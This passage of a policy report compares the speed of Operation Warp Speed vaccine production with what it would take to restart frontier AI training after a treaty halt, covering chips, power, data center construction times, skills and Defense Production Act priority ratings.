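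None of these ratios isolates the program's effect. If the plants had been prepared only after authorization, at Merck's pace, the first commercial doses would have come 18 months after the sequence instead of 11. Early manufacturing therefore made the process 1.6 times faster, and even this figure overstates the program's effect because it includes work that Pfizer funded. The tenfold figure reflects everything that went right in 2020, including the use of decades of publicly funded science and an epidemic that filled the trials with cases, so planners can't expect a purchase contract and a priority rating alone to make a project ten times faster.

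### Why Europe and India overtook American plants

In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to make 100 million doses available. It was also first to 200 million. Yet by the end of 2021 its total of 1 billion was far behind the European Union's 2.5 billion and India's 1.6 billion. These are estimates from the data company Airfinity, which counts doses delivered and assigns them to the place where the drug substance was made. (It also counts Moderna's Swiss plant as part of the European Union.)

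Population explains some of India's lead over the United States but none of Europe's. The United States made about three doses per resident, India slightly more than one, and the European Union between five and six.

Pfizer's vaccine accounted for most of the European lead. Plants in the United States made about 600 million doses of it in 2021, and European plants made nearly three times as many. The difference of roughly 1.1 billion doses is about three-quarters of the total gap between the two economies. BioNTech opened a new plant in Germany and hired five more fill-finish contractors, while Pfizer expanded in Belgium and began using a plant in Ireland. Moderna also supplied considerably more from Europe than from the United States.

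Two companies with successful American plants did most of their growing outside the United States. Bown thinks one reason was their contracts with the U.S. government, which owned the first doses made on American soil. The companies didn't know when it would let them export, so they needed separate supply chains abroad to serve other customers on time. Once those chains existed, expanding them was safer than adding capacity in a country that might keep the output.

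The government also had little domestic reason to ask for more. By 1 April 2021 it had ordered 1.2 billion doses and expected to have enough for every adult by the end of May. Officials could have combined foreign orders into new contracts that required Pfizer and Moderna to expand their American plants. Instead, other countries mostly had to wait their turn. On 30 July the government ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for poorer countries, but the contract apparently didn't require new capacity, and it let Pfizer make the doses outside the United States.

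A large expansion would have been politically difficult in any case. Like their suppliers, Pfizer and Moderna faced a fall in demand after the pandemic, so they would have wanted generous payment for new plants. But they were already making enormous profits, so politicians had reason to fear a public outcry if the government offered more. Shortages of inputs also limited what money could buy in early 2021.

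India's lead came from the AstraZeneca vaccine. The Serum Institute alone made about 1.4 billion doses of it, 40% more than American plants made of all Covid-19 vaccines combined. The United States had spent heavily on the AstraZeneca vaccine, but it became important mainly in other countries. American plants supplied 4 million doses of it. The FDA had not authorized it, and production at Emergent ended after the contamination there.

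India didn't offer its vaccine manufacturers subsidies until April 2021, yet its total output passed that of the United States two months later. Early government money doesn't easily explain this. The Serum Institute already made vaccines on a vast scale before the pandemic, and it had customers in many countries and a technology that suited its plants. Early federal contracts helped put the United States ahead at first, but they didn't make up for its smaller permanent industry or give companies a reason to keep expanding once Americans had enough vaccine.

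Europe also took risks, and some failed. The German company CureVac built a supply chain for a billion doses from scratch, and all of it went to waste when the vaccine failed in trials.

### Other American production efforts

Operation Warp Speed is one case, and people remember it because it worked. Other American efforts to raise production quickly have had mixed results.

| Effort | Target | Time | Output |
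|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine, 2009 | 120 million doses by mid-October, later cut to 45 million | About six months from the first US cases | About 16 million doses in late October |
| Ventilators, 2020 | 180,906 | About six months | Most delivered by 30 September |
| Artillery shells, 2022–26 | 100,000 a month by October 2025 | More than three years | 36,000 a month in March 2026 |
| Patriot interceptors, 2026 | 3,203 requested for fiscal 2027, up from 341 | Deliveries follow later | These are requests, not output |

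The 2009 flu vaccine reached its first recipients less than six months after doctors found the new strain in the United States, about twice as fast as the Covid-19 vaccine. Manufacturers make a new flu vaccine every year, so they only had to change the strain. But the virus grew poorly in the eggs they used, and most of the doses came after the autumn wave had peaked. GAO later found that the gap between what officials promised and what arrived damaged the government's credibility.

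Ventilator production went better. HHS put priority ratings on nine contracts, and two partnerships, General Electric with Ford and Ventec with General Motors, were to make nearly 80,000 of the machines. The designs already existed, and the carmakers had idle capacity. An official told GAO that most of the ventilators had arrived by the end of September. By then hospitals needed fewer, and HHS had cut two of the orders.

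Expanding artillery shell production has been much slower. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army set out to raise production of 155-millimeter howitzer shells from about 14,000 a month to just over 100,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that by March 2026 the Army had achieved about a quarter of the planned increase. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the limiting step was making the metal bodies. The Army had spent $469 million on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was meant to help, but it had produced no usable parts since opening in 2024, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026).

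Most of the increase in missile production is still only planned. The Patriot figures come from *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, by the think tank CSIS. The National reported in *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) that President Trump used the Defense Production Act in June 2026 to boost weapon supplies after the war with Iran had run down stocks. The defense analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network, in *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), that planners after the Cold War expected short regional wars and built an industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates. In November, GAO warned that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements, according to *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026).

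CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* reports "meaningful progress", with roughly 10,000 new firms in the defense market over two years. These new suppliers may raise output later.

Vaccines had a physical advantage over shells because one batch yields millions of doses, while every shell needs its own forged metal body. At Johnson & Johnson's batch size of about 15 million doses, 20 good batches would have met the program's whole target. Priority ratings don't explain the difference in speed, because the Defense Department uses them routinely.

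## What would have to be rebuilt to restart frontier AI training

AI hardware has no equivalent of a vaccine batch that yields millions of doses. Someone has to make, install and connect every chip, and the largest sites now hold hundreds of thousands of them. The amount of this work needed for a restart would depend mostly on what the halt left in place.

### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large number of chips connected so that they can work on the same job. Building and using one takes ten things:

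1. Accelerators. These chips do the arithmetic. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google and Amazon use their own designs.
2. High-bandwidth memory. Stacks of memory chips beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
3. Advanced packaging. This manufacturing step joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit.
4. Networking. Switches and cables let the accelerators exchange results constantly during training.
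5. Buildings.
6. Cooling. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat.
7. Power supply. A site needs a grid connection or its own generators, plus transformers to change the voltage.
8. Software. It splits the job across the accelerators and recovers when some of them fail.
9. Model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that still has them can continue from an old model instead of starting again.
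10. Staff who know how to run all of this at full scale.

An AI chip needs processors, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is short of memory. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's.

A site can't use its chips without enough cooling either. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 209,000 H100-equivalents until early November, down from 276,000 in July. (An H100-equivalent is the peak computing performance of one Nvidia H100.)

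Companies can make chips and prepare a site at the same time, but installation has to wait for both:

time to a working cluster = the longer of (getting chips, preparing a powered site) + installation and testing

Getting chips sooner saves no time if the site isn't ready. In remarks quoted in the investor newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried about having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

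Software and weights are much easier to keep than hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. Software and weights would probably survive any halt unless an agreement required developers to delete them.

### The size of a current frontier cluster

By late 2026 the largest AI data centers had reached about a gigawatt of power capacity. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the computing figures come from Epoch AI's data center directory.

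| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |

Colossus 2 belonged to xAI until that company merged into SpaceX in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes clusters that add up to at least 440,000 Nvidia GPUs. Each GPU has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI puts the cost of the site at $35.8 billion, about twice the total value of the 2020 contracts with all six vaccine developers.

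The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20% to 40%.

A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there, because owners can divide a site among many jobs or share it with other companies. SpaceX, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A fair benchmark for late 2026 is several hundred thousand recent Nvidia GPUs and nearly a gigawatt of power.

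That benchmark will soon be out of date. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. In its July 2025 policy paper *Build AI in America*, Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028.

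### Three starting points

What a restart would need depends on which of these situations the halt leaves behind:

- A: the clusters are intact, and are either idle or serving users.
- B: the chips are intact, but their owners have dispersed them or moved them to monitored sites.
- C: the chips are gone, or factories stopped making them years ago.

| Part | A: clusters intact | B: chips moved | C: chips gone |
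|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, with memory and packaging | Present | Present, but in the wrong places | Missing |
| Networking | Present, if built for training | Partly missing | Missing |
| Buildings, cooling and power | Present | Present only if someone kept them free | Possibly in other use |
| Software and weights | Present | Present | Present, but written for old chips |
| Staff with recent training experience | Depends on the length of the halt | Depends on the length of the halt | Mostly missing |

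If the clusters are intact, restarting training mainly requires getting the machines back from their current users, since inference and training can run on the same chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's models were running on a million Amazon chips, most of them used for inference.

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a filing quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). If SpaceX wanted those chips for its own training run, waiting out the notice period could take longer than the technical work.

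Clusters that serve users are probably better preparation for a restart than idle ones, because their staff replace failed parts, keep the cooling running and notice faults. Pfizer's busy factories were similarly in better shape in 2020 than Emergent's reserve plant. But some users will have to lose service when training resumes.

A long halt could also change what companies build. According to Anthropic's policy paper, training needs enormous numbers of chips physically linked in one place, while inference suits a network of smaller sites near customers. If companies could buy chips only for inference, they might spread the new chips across many smaller sites. The country could then have far more computing power than before the halt but few places to train a frontier model.

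### What the draft treaty would do with existing chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave the United States between A and B. Governments would first find existing chips, using supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring and inspections. A site as large as Colossus 2 could presumably stay in place as a monitored facility, but smaller owners with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to one.

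Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips to check whether owners were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some inspections. The draft would track newly made chips rather than end production, so it wouldn't lead to C unless manufacturers lost their market.

The limit of 16 chips fits the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations for a training run. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so a run at the ceiling takes

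10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days

Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do that much work, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and Colossus 2 would take about 15 minutes. A country in situation B could therefore exceed the ceiling with a thousand chips and one ordinary data center, but returning to the frontier would require bringing hundreds of thousands of chips back together.

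Modern designs would make a cluster easier to move. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes how xAI used the rack as its standard building block, with servers, liquid cooling and networking designed to go together. Nvidia's usual rack for these chips holds 72 GPUs, so Colossus 2 would be about 6,100 racks. Trucks could move those in weeks, but finding a free building with a gigawatt of power and cooling would be much harder.

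Chips also age while idle. IFP spreads their cost over four years when it estimates data center running costs. That is an accounting assumption, and chips can work for longer, but after a halt of five or ten years many would be worn out or far less efficient than newer designs. A halt that starts in B can therefore end close to C.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Rebuilding the sites for surviving chips would therefore cost roughly $14 billion per gigawatt, while replacing the chips at surviving sites would cost roughly $30 billion per gigawatt and require working chip factories.

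### Where four months and twelve months come from

Finke's figure of 4 months is for Colossus 1, a completed frontier facility in Epoch AI's database, and the figure of 12 months is for Colossus 2, a planned gigawatt site in the same database.

xAI set the four-month record at Colossus 1. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. By 2 September the company had 100,000 H100s running on 139 megawatts, 131 days later. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company counts 122 days and adds that it had been told to expect 24 months.

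xAI gained much of its speed by moving into a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building, and by generating most of its own electricity. According to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*, the site opened with a grid connection of only 8 megawatts and a dozen or so gas turbines, which quickly caused a backlash. The permanent grid equipment took much longer, and workers were still connecting the second substation in March 2025, six months after the cluster was running.

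The twelve-month figure was xAI's own forecast for Colossus 2. In November 2025 Epoch AI reported it as the low end of a range, with the sites it tracked expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. Land clearing for Colossus 2 had begun on 28 February 2025, and the site passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June 2026. That took 13 to 15½ months, or 1 to 3½ months longer than xAI had forecast.

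The New Carlisle dates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Power again means power for computing hardware, and the last column is that power divided by the construction time.

| Site | Construction began | Milestone | Months | MW per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 139 MW, September 2024 | 4.3 | 32 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 7.7 | 31 |
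| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 946 MW, June 2026 | 15.5 | 61 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 | 16.5 | 24 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 910 MW, March 2026 | 25.5 | 36 |

Colossus 1 added no more megawatts per month than Amazon's more conventional project in Indiana. It finished so early largely because it was small, with only 9% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has now. Four months is a good estimate for starting some training in an existing building, but it is too short for rebuilding a current frontier site.

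Other published figures for Colossus 2 are shorter. Friedman (2026), in *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, cites the SpaceX filing's figure of 91 days for the first cluster. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's dates imply nearly eight months. The company probably started its count after some of the site work. Counting from the first land clearing is more useful for planning a restart.

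### How long it takes to get chips

Restart estimates based on construction records also assume that the company can get chips and electrical equipment when it needs them, which might not be true after a halt.

Chipmakers publish little about their current production times, so these figures are rough estimates. An advanced processor spends three or four months in the chip factory, and packaging and testing take another month or two. High-bandwidth memory takes about as long as the processor, but another factory can make it at the same time. A finished accelerator therefore takes four to six months to make from a blank wafer, if every factory in the chain is running and has room for the order.

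According to Epoch AI, companies had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. Replacing the chips in Colossus 2 would take only about 7% of that total. A working chip industry could supply them in months if other customers waited, and legal powers over suppliers might help secure that priority.

If the factories had closed, the country would first need new production lines or entire factories, and people who could run them. New chip factories usually take years to build and more time to reach good yields. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times also grow as AI companies expand their computing power. Companies could once rent small amounts, then had to negotiate for tens of thousands of chips, and now depend on new data centers and more chip factories.

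Much of this supply chain is also abroad. Taiwan makes most leading accelerators, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. In situation C, the United States would have to either depend on foreign companies to restart production or build far more capacity at home.

### How long it takes to get power

Electrical equipment has some of the longest waits. American makers of transformers and circuit breakers had lead times of about three years in mid-2025, according to Anthropic.

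xAI built a gigawatt site in 15½ months despite long lead times for equipment. A lead time applies to a new order that joins the back of the queue, and a company can avoid that delay by ordering early, importing equipment, or buying from someone who doesn't need it yet. Much of a three-year wait is probably time spent behind other customers' orders, as it was for bioreactor bags in 2021. After a halt, the queue might be much shorter, or manufacturers might have cut their capacity to match lower demand.

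Gas turbines have been just as scarce. In early 2025 IFP cited a report that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030. That backlog reflects existing orders, not the time needed to build a turbine, and xAI still found enough turbines for its Memphis sites. A full-sized gas plant takes longer to build. Anthropic expected construction after permitting to take up to two years for a gigawatt data center and at least as long for some gas plants.

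New grid connections are slower still. Anthropic reports that utilities typically take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten years on average. A restart at an old site avoids most of these delays if the owner has kept the site's connection. If the owner gave it up to save money during the halt, the utility may have promised the power to someone else.

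### Installation and testing

Once the building and chips are ready, workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. To estimate dates from satellite images, Epoch AI allows 150 days between finishing a roof and starting operation, and longer if the cooling or power isn't ready. It added four months for buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle because workers hadn't finished the cooling units. The 150 days is a rule of thumb, so individual sites can differ.

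A site that only needs new racks should be quicker. xAI says it doubled Colossus 1, which was already running, to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Epoch AI doesn't show that capacity in operation until February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000 chips.

| Part | Time | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer to finished accelerator, in running factories | 4–6 months | Rough allowance |
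| High-bandwidth memory | Similar, at the same time | Rough allowance |
| Transformers | About 3 years for a new order | 2025 |
| Large gas turbines | Largest maker sold out beyond 2030 | Early 2025 |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 4–6 years | 2025 |
| Small site in an existing building | About 4 months | 2024 |
| Gigawatt site | 13–25 months | 2024–26 |
| Finished roof to operation | About 5 months | 2025–26 |

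The last three rows overlap because the construction times for whole sites already include installation. All the figures come from a boom, when the industry had more money than it could spend on equipment. Suppliers would have less work after a halt, but also fewer trained people and perhaps fewer factories.

### Skills that fade during a halt

Nobody has stopped frontier training long enough to measure how fast the skills disappear. The nearest evidence in the vaccine program is Emergent's reserve plant, which had the equipment but not a practiced workforce.

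Some of the necessary skills would survive almost any halt. If existing models kept serving users, operators would still run large data centers and replace failed chips every day. Electricians and pipefitters could keep their skills by working on other buildings, though there might not be enough of them for a restart. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene had more than 5,000 workers, in a country with about 800,000 electricians. If other industries had hired these workers during the halt, data center builders would have to hire them back.

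Skill at large-scale training would be harder to preserve. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chips working on a single job involves problems that don't appear in small experiments, and engineers learn to solve many of them by running large jobs. If 15% of a training team (an invented figure) moved to other work each year and nobody replaced them, the team would keep 72% of its people after two years, 44% after five and 20% after ten. A company could rehire some of those who left, but those who stayed would be out of practice.

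The draft by Scher and colleagues would deliberately worsen this loss by banning research that contributes to frontier AI. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Researchers who could no longer do their work would presumably find other careers, and students would have little reason to enter the field.

Written records could slow the loss of skills, and AI itself might help. The draft would leave existing models in use, and Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies said in 2025 that AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. A model trained before the halt could help a new team understand old training software. No vaccine maker in 2020 had comparable help, so the loss of skills may be less severe for AI than it was for Emergent.

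### How better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed

A restart may not need as much hardware as the country had before the halt. If methods kept improving during a halt at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the hardware needed to match the old frontier in the same training time would shrink quickly. Starting from the size of Colossus 2, after *n* years it would be

1,112,000 ÷ 3^n H100-equivalents

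The last column shows the result if research moved at half the pace, which means a threefold gain every two years.

| Length of halt | Full pace of research | Half pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,112,000 | 1,112,000 |
| 1 year | 371,000 | 642,000 |
| 2 years | 124,000 | 371,000 |
| 3 years | 41,000 | 214,000 |
| 5 years | 4,600 | 71,000 |

After two years at full pace, a cluster not much bigger than the original Colossus 1, which xAI built in about four months, would be enough to restart frontier training. After five years, the chips would cost about $140 million at 2025 prices. Many companies could afford that, and inspectors would struggle to find such a small cluster. Newer chips would also save power. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 720 at Colossus 1 in 2024.

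The five-year figures are speculative. The threefold rate comes from a period in which companies had more computing power for experiments every year, and some improvements only show their value in very large runs. Researchers working under a ceiling on computing power might progress much more slowly. The table lists the hardware needed to match the old frontier. If a rival had kept training in secret, catching up would take more hardware.

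If an agreement limited only computation, as Finke assumes, researchers would stay in practice and keep reducing the number of chips they need. Under the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States would come out of the halt needing nearly as much hardware as before, with fewer people who knew how to use it.

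## Whether priority ratings would speed up chips, power and data centers

After most kinds of halt, AI companies would have to place new orders for accelerators, servers, transformers or turbines. If suppliers were busy with other customers, a priority rating could put those orders first, as it did for vaccine makers. But much of the scarcest hardware comes from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which don't have to obey American ratings. The law behind the ratings has also become unreliable. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and as of 5 December 2026 it was due to expire again in six days.

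### The Commerce Department's rules

Ratings for computers and electrical equipment would fall under the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), not the HHS rule for health products. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) calls DPAS the most frequently used of the priority rules. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year, according to a GAO count cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note to contractors by the law firm Haynes Boone. If the Defense Department placed the orders for a restart, it would have far more experience with ratings than HHS had in 2020.

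Before an agency can rate an order, the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security Department has to decide that the program behind it is necessary for national defense. Commerce's list of approved programs already includes military electronics and communications equipment, which could plausibly cover a computing cluster the Pentagon ordered. An AI company couldn't rate its own purchases just because it wanted to train a model. The government would have to order something from the company, as it ordered vaccine doses from Moderna, and the company could then pass the rating on to its suppliers.

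The Commerce and HHS rules on acceptance and quantity are much the same, and both exempt items that a supplier makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Amazon, for example, designs Trainium chips, puts them in its own data centers and rents out time on them. It could probably refuse a rated order for the chips but not one for computing time.

Both rules also require separate approval before a company can use its rating to buy production equipment. Pfizer's first rating seems to have left out its filling pumps for a similar reason. The requirement could cause more trouble for AI than it did for vaccines, because Commerce's definition includes capital equipment used to provide a service. If the government ordered a year of computing time, the cloud company would need approval to rate its purchases of new GPUs, but if the government ordered the cluster itself, the rating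 would cover the GPUs as part of the product.

The Energy Department has its own priority rules for fuel and electricity, so one data center could need ratings under two systems. Neither system can grant a permit or approve a grid connection.

### Following one order

Suppose a halt has ended and the Defense Department gives a cloud company a DO-rated contract for a cluster the size of Colossus 2, with about 440,000 Nvidia GPUs. The cloud company puts the rating on its order to Nvidia, an American firm that has to accept it.

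How much time a priority rating saves depends on Nvidia's backlog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia ships 300,000 GPUs a month and has a year's output on order, all unrated. An ordinary order placed today would start arriving in twelve months, while a rated order could take the next six weeks of output and make every other customer wait about six weeks longer. Nvidia decides which customer gets each finished GPU, so it could fill the rated order first without help from its foreign suppliers.

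Other cloud companies, AI developers and foreign buyers would have to wait. If the government also rated orders for the cluster owner's main American competitors, none of these companies would gain an advantage over the others, just as equal ratings gave none of the six vaccine developers an advantage. Officials could give one company a DX rating, but then they would have to choose which AI developer goes first.

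#### Chips from Taiwan

Nvidia has no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and TSMC's plants in Taiwan don't have to honor a rating that Nvidia passes on. A rating can therefore change who gets Nvidia's GPUs but not how many TSMC makes.

Many of TSMC's largest customers are American, including Apple, AMD and Broadcom, so the US government could still press them to give up production slots to Nvidia. TSMC would have to agree, though, and such a swap would be an untested use of the Act.

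Taiwanese supply might also become less dependable just when the United States needed it most. The United States would most likely rush a restart because it believed China had broken the agreement, and a confrontation with China would put shipments from Taiwan at risk.

American plants can replace only part of this supply. TSMC's Arizona factory has to obey a rating because it is in the United States, even though its owner is foreign. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the factory's first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Intel does some advanced packaging in New Mexico. Amkor, a packaging company, was building a large plant in Arizona, but in 2025 it didn't expect to start production until early 2028. Under those plans, American factories in late 2026 could make a useful number of processors but package few of them into finished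 AI accelerators.

#### Memory from South Korea

High-bandwidth memory is harder still. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it, and the American company Micron has made its supply in Asia. On the schedules the companies announced in 2025, Micron's new factory in Idaho would produce its first memory wafers in 2027, and SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana would open in 2028. A rating could oblige Micron to put an American order first, as it could Nvidia, but it couldn't oblige the two Korean companies to do so.

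The Pentagon has a security of supply arrangement with South Korea, signed in 2023. Each government can ask companies in the other country to put its defense orders first, but the companies don't have to agree. The Pentagon's 2024 list of 18 partners with such arrangements didn't include Taiwan.

Even a cooperative Korean company might be unable to help much. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. If it moved one American order forward, it would have to delay another customer's, and that customer might well be supplying another American AI company.

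#### Servers, transformers and turbines

Server builders put the GPUs into racks. In 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build its systems in Texas, where a rating would apply, but much of the assembly for American customers has taken place in Mexico and Taiwan. Companies can expand assembly more easily than chip production, so a rating probably matters less for assembly. The optical transceivers that connect the racks are a bigger problem, because Chinese companies make many of them. If a dispute with China had prompted the restart, a rating would not help buyers get those transceivers.

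Ratings could save more time on electrical equipment. For example, a hypothetical factory that makes 10 large transformers a month and has 360 on order has a three-year queue. A rated order for 20 transformers would need only two months of its production slots, plus the time to design them and get materials. The rating would also apply to the factory's order for core steel, which only one American company makes. But the United States imports most of its large transformers, and a rating can't move an order forward at a foreign plant.

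Gas turbines are a better case for priority ratings. GE Vernova builds them in South Carolina, and new buyers have faced waits of years. Much of that wait comes from other customers' orders, which a rating can postpone.

Moving these orders could cause harm. A utility that lost its place might be replacing a failed transformer or adding power for a growing city. GAO similarly reported in 2022 that using the Act could take scarce chips from makers of lifesaving medical equipment. Drug companies lost production slots to vaccines for a few months, but a utility that lost its turbine slot might have to run an old plant for another year.

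A company can't use a rating to hire electricians, because the Act excludes employment contracts. But it could put a rating on a contract with an electrical firm, which might then have to move its crews from other building sites.

| Supplier | Does it have to obey a rating? | What a rating could move forward | Who would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes, if it sells computing time | Use of existing clusters | Other AI developers and users |
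| Nvidia | Yes | Finished GPUs | Other data center owners |
| TSMC in Taiwan | No | Nothing directly | – |
| TSMC in Arizona | Yes | Processors, most still needing packaging in Asia | Other chip designers |
| SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | No | Nothing directly | – |
| Server builders in Texas | Yes | Assembly | Other data center owners |
| American transformer and turbine plants | Yes | Orders that might otherwise wait years | Utilities and other industries |

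### Does the Act cover AI computing?

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes that the government buy GPUs for a public cloud, a computing service for research and other public purposes. It argues that the Act would let officials use Title III to buy the GPUs and Title I to get them ahead of other customers.

The argument depends on the Act's definition of national defense, which includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security. Congress added this language in 2003. According to Dodge, the Senate committee relied partly on a commission that had named computing equipment and software as critical infrastructure. The government also lists information technology as one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the Reagan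 administration used the Act to support research on machine intelligence and microelectronics.

In a more recent precedent, the Biden administration used Title I in 2022 for baby formula ingredients, on the ground that shortages threatened the food supply chain, which counts as critical infrastructure. If officials can interpret national defense broadly enough to cover baby formula, they could plausibly include the chips that run military AI.

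Dodge writes that before using Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't get enough of it without a significant dislocation of the civilian market that causes appreciable hardship. The Act itself requires these findings for controlling the *general distribution* of a material in the civilian market, so a single rated contract for a military cluster probably wouldn't need them. The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, which would hardly be possible if each one required the findings. An order allocating the whole country's GPUs would need both. If chips were plentiful after a halt, officials might struggle to show scarcity, but they would also have little need for the power.

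One objection to using the Act for a restart is that the words "protection and restoration" fit repairing a damaged cloud service better than building a training cluster larger than any before it. Another is that a public research cloud differs from a private company's frontier model, which the company would sell to everyone. Officials could respond by ordering a model or a cluster for government use, but a court might ask whether the government needed all of it.

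In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects more broadly that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. That criticism is mainly about subsidies, but it applies to priority ratings too. Judges have also become more skeptical when agencies claim vast economic powers under general language in old laws. A court might therefore want clearer authority before letting officials direct most of the country's AI chips to one project.

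The government would probably win a court challenge over a cluster that the Pentagon ordered for its own use. Title I covers contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and judges usually defer to presidents on defense. The government's case would be much weaker if officials used the Act to help a commercial AI company catch up with its competitors.

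### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against the AI developer Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the military but would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop those limits, and it refused. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's department moved to label the company a supply chain risk instead of using the Act.

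We can learn little from the threat about whether ratings could speed up a restart, because the dispute was over Anthropic's terms of sale, not over whether the military had to wait behind other customers. The Commerce rule, like the HHS one, lets suppliers insist on their regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms and that a model without them was a different product. The department didn't go ahead, so no court had to decide.

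In a restart, a rated order could require a cloud company to sell computing time to the government first. It is much less clear that the government could require an AI company to train a new model that the company thought was unsafe. The government couldn't use a rating to make individual researchers do the work.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Act on AI developers, but only to collect information. His executive order invoked Title VII to require companies to report on their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

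### A law that keeps expiring

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years. One ran from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and the other from October to November 2025.

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act expires | – |
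| November 2025 | Congress revives it | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense law extends it | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extends it | 11 December 2026 |

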